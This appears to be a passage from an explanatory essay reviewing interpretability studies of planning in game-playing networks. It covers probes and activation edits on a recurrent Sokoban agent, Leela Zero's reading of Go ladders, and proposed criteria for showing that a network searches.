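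Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8×8 grids with four boxes and four targets.

This network is recurrent, not a transformer. It runs its three convolutional layers three times before every move, with the same weights, and carries its internal state over to the next move. Each run through the layers is called a tick. If the network learns one rule for extending a route by a square, it can apply that rule repeatedly. Leela's 15 layers have separate weights, so Leela would have to learn such a rule several times, and its computation ends after the last layer. Search in a recurrent network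 is therefore weak evidence that Leela searches too. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network that isn't recurrent.

Linear probes were trained to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer and had just 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a route by itself. It still did far better than a probe on the raw board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

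The routes also change as the network computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the decoded routes became better predictions of what the agent later did.

A set of handmade levels shows why the extra time helps. The agent starts next to a box that it could push straight onto a nearby target. But this target is at the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the far end, so that push makes the level unsolvable. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps for length 10 and three for length 14. The entrance looks the same in every version, so recognising a pattern there can't explain the difference.

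Some of the delay may be the time information needs to travel along the corridor, because a convolution connects only neighbouring squares. The decoded routes suggest that travel time is not the only cause. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a route grows backwards from the far box until it reaches the entrance, and the agent's plan for the first box then changes.

### Changing the route

The most important difference from the chess results is that edits to the Sokoban network produce specific new plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The unedited agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route, and at one square they added the vector for the direction that starts the long route. They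 left the network to fill in the rest of the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so general damage can't explain these results. The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied considerably between sets, but the probe's vectors did much better in the last layer.

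Evidence that the network evaluates routes before rejecting them is less systematic. In one example, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box, but switches to a longer route a few ticks later. In other examples, the network first assigns two boxes to the same target and then redirects one. The researchers also added walls in the middle of some levels, and the network replaced the blocked routes. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the network sometimes failed to switch to it.

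### An algorithm for Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this behaviour from the weights of another network with the same design. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan directly from 59 of the 96 channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

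The network starts short route segments at the boxes and targets. Its convolutions then extend them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, favouring straight lines over turns. When a route reaches a wall, the network writes negative values into the channels. The same convolutions spread these values back along the route, which erases its last few squares and leaves room for an alternative. Where two routes need the same square, each direction suppresses the others, and the strongest one remains.

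Several interventions support this description. When the researchers removed the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

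They also tested the account of backtracking by making the negative values positive. In channels that represent moves more than about ten steps away, this stopped the neighbouring piece of route from fading in 85.1% of cases. In channels for nearer moves, where negative values also have other functions, it did so in 48.9% of cases. In one level, the edited network planned a route through a wall.

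This is a simple form of search by the definition used here, because the network extends several routes and drops those that run into obstacles. However, it doesn't calculate how good each successful route is. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect first.

This led to a prediction that the network would choose a longer route if that route got a head start. To test it, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and wrote most of both into the network's starting state. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route. With three missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

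The account also explains why the network fails on large levels. It trained on 10×10 grids (including the outer walls), and it solves a zigzag level only up to size 15×15. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, so the two ends don't meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25×25. With scaled weights, it also solved a different level at 40×40. The main text gives the factor for that level as 1.4, but in the appendix a factor of 1.4 leaves the network stuck in a loop. The researchers already knew that the network failed on large levels, so the intervention confirmed an explanation rather than a prediction made in advance.

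Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks of the same design. They still can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an irrelevant object by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### A ladder in Go that the network does not play out

A network can also accurately judge a long sequence of moves without representing the sequence. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the attacker threatens to capture a group of stones with every move and the defender has only one way to extend it. The stones form a diagonal staircase, and the attacker captures the group when the staircase reaches the edge of the board. The group escapes if the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in its path. A human player can check for a ladder breaker by following the diagonal across the board.

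Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero, a Go engine with a 40-layer convolutional network, reads ladders. Like the chess network, Leela Zero's network learns to predict the result of a tree search. Du compared 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

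Most of this difference passes through one channel. When Du patched channel 118 in the first five layers, the log probability of the ladder move changed by 79.9% of the full difference between the two positions. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%.

Information in this network travels about two squares per layer, so it can cross about eight diagonal squares in four layers. A ladder takes four moves to advance one diagonal square. Playing out a ladder across eight squares would therefore require computing about 32 moves in four layers, or eight per layer. Du concludes that the network uses simple heuristics instead.

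Channel 118 also barely changes when Du moves a stone so that there is no longer a ladder. It therefore seems to detect stones along a diagonal, whether or not a ladder would run there. Ladders in the other three directions each appear to have a similar channel, as one would expect if the network had learned patterns. The network also judges unusually short and long ladders less well. Du suggests that it struggles with the long ones because they were rare in its training games.

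Some other channels seemed to play out the ladder, but they did not affect the network's choice. Someone who had only looked at the activations could easily have reported internal search. The breaker also stands on a square that later moves would use, so the network's choice depends on a future move's square, with no sign that the network represents the move itself. This is close to p.b.'s objection to the chess results. The patching results for Leela go somewhat further, because patching had large effects in the middle layers at squares that were identical in both positions.

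### What a full demonstration includes

These cases suggest four requirements for showing that a network searches:

- **A decodable plan.** Probes or individual channels should reveal later steps much better than the raw input does.
- **Edits that redirect behaviour.** Writing a different plan into the activations should make the network carry out that plan, not merely perform worse.
- **Evaluation of rejected alternatives.** The network should represent options it doesn't choose and drop them because of where they lead.
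- **An algorithm that predicts failures.** Researchers should be able to say in advance which problems the network will get wrong, or where its method will stop working.

The first two would be enough to show look-ahead if the plan covers later moves and affects the current move. The third distinguishes search from following a single line. The fourth makes it much harder for a collection of patterns to produce the same results, because researchers can test the algorithm on problems unlike those in training.

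| System | Decodable plan | Edits redirect behaviour | Evaluates rejected alternatives | Algorithm predicts failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-path transformer | Yes | Not shown | Barely: it only checks whether the next nodes are dead ends | Partly: its depth predicts where backward tracing stops being enough |
| Sokoban networks | Yes | Yes | Yes, though mostly in worked examples | Partly: researchers predicted when it would take a longer route |
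| Leela Zero on ladders | No: the channels that resemble a plan have no effect | No | No | No, though weak results on long ladders, which are rare, fit a pattern detector |
| Leela on chess puzzles | Yes, for selected puzzles | No | Partly: damaging one line favours another | No |

Leela's row combines the work of Jenner and colleagues with Cruz's tests on positions with two good lines. The gap in the second column may partly reflect the tools used. Jenner's team tried to steer Leela by subtracting their probe's direction, but a probe can give weight to activations that merely accompany a plan. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could force a different next action in 53.2% of cases by editing the channels for the agent's own movements, compared with 20.7% using a probe's directions. For box movements, the difference was much smaller (86.3% against 82.5%). Better directions might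 therefore allow researchers to steer Leela towards a chosen line.

Chess also makes the third requirement harder to meet, because a line is good only if it works against the opponent's best reply. The trees and the Sokoban levels have no opponent, so a route that reaches the goal is good. To show that Leela searches in this sense, researchers would have to find a reply that refutes a tempting move, remove that reply from the activations, and check that Leela then plays the move. So far, patching the squares of the opponent's replies has had no significant effect of its own.
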